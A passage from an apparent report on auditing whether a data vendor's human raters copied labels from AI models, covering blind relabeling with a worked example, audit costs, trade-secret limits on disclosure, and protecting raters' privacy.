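3. Experts determine the right answers without seeing anyone else's labels.
4. The buyer runs several models that the vendor might have used on the same items.
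5. An analyst compares the delivered labels with the blind labels, the experts' answers and each model's answers.

If the records show no suggestions for any of the 400 items, and the logs are honest, the share of assisted labels in the dataset is probably below about 0.8%. The comparison helps test whether the logs are honest. Suppose that one model gets 300 of the items right and 100 wrong, and that the results look like this:

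| | Blind relabels | Delivered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 78% |
| Match the model | 65% | 80% |
| Repeat the model's mistakes | 20 of 100 | 54 of 100 |

An accuracy check alone would show little difference between the two sets, but the delivered labels repeat the model's mistakes far more often. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Greater skill wouldn't explain it either, because better raters should make fewer of these mistakes. If the adoption formula for pre-filled ratings applies here, raters took about 43% of their labels from the model or a similar one.

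The buyer should still ask for an explanation before accusing anyone. The vendor's raters might have relied on a website that the model had also learned from, or misread a guideline in the same way as the model did. A log of thousands of model calls on these items would be much stronger evidence of copying. Finding no sign of copying doesn't prove the labels are blind, because raters may have used a model the buyer didn't test.

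For written answers, the buyer can have people answer a sample of the same prompts without a model, generate fresh drafts from likely models, and check which set the delivered answers resemble more. Researchers first suspected the post-edited reference at WMT because it was unusually close to one system's output. Such closeness is better evidence than an AI-text detector's result. If the vendor admits to using drafts, the buyer should ask for the originals and compare them directly with the delivered answers.

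If ordinary labels cost $1 and expert labels cost $15, as in the earlier routing example, relabeling this sample costs $6,400, or 6.4% of the purchase. A sample of 400 gives almost the same precision for a million labels, so the audit costs a smaller share of the purchase as datasets grow. A buyer with only 5,000 labels could reduce the cost by starting with the logs and a smaller sample, but would then detect only heavy copying.

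### Cost, trade secrets and raters' privacy

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that documentation always takes time, and think dataset creators will probably do it only if it fits into their existing work. This is a reason to have the labeling platform create the records automatically. If each record is 5 kilobytes, a million need only 5 gigabytes of storage.

Written reasons are more expensive. If a rater earns $30 an hour and spends 20 seconds on each explanation, 100,000 explanations cost about $16,700. A project could ask for reasons on a random tenth of items and on every edit that changes a fact, which would provide most of the evidence at a fraction of the cost. Good records can also save work later. IBM tested the Data & Trust Alliance's standards to see if they could speed up its internal reviews of datasets.

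California's legislators have already weakened the law to protect trade secrets. According to the law firm ECJ, they replaced a "description of each dataset" with the high-level summary because they recognized that a developer's selection of datasets might itself be proprietary. That is a reasonable objection to publishing a list of a developer's sources, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of labels in each grade, since a competitor would learn little from knowing that 10% were blind.

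The buyer also needs to know which model generated the draft labels, so that it can check the model provider's terms and avoid using a related model as the judge. A vendor can disclose the model's identity under a confidentiality agreement and show its prompts only to an independent auditor. If the vendor refuses to identify the model even under such an agreement, the buyer shouldn't use the labels for testing.

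Rater privacy is the most serious objection, because a detailed record of a label also documents someone's work. One of MLCommons' examples attaches an annotator's ID, gender and age to each label. On a project with 20 pharmacists, those details could easily identify one of them, and timestamps would show when she worked and how often she paused.

Most of the useful evidence doesn't require that much personal information. The vendor can give each rater a different code for each client, and replace exact clock times with the number of seconds since the item appeared. The software should log events on the task page without taking screenshots of the rater's computer. Some buyers need demographic details to study how different groups judge the same item, so the vendor can keep those details in a separate file with restricted access. The vendor can also set a date for deleting the list that links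 codes to names, as long as the date leaves raters enough time to dispute any accusation.
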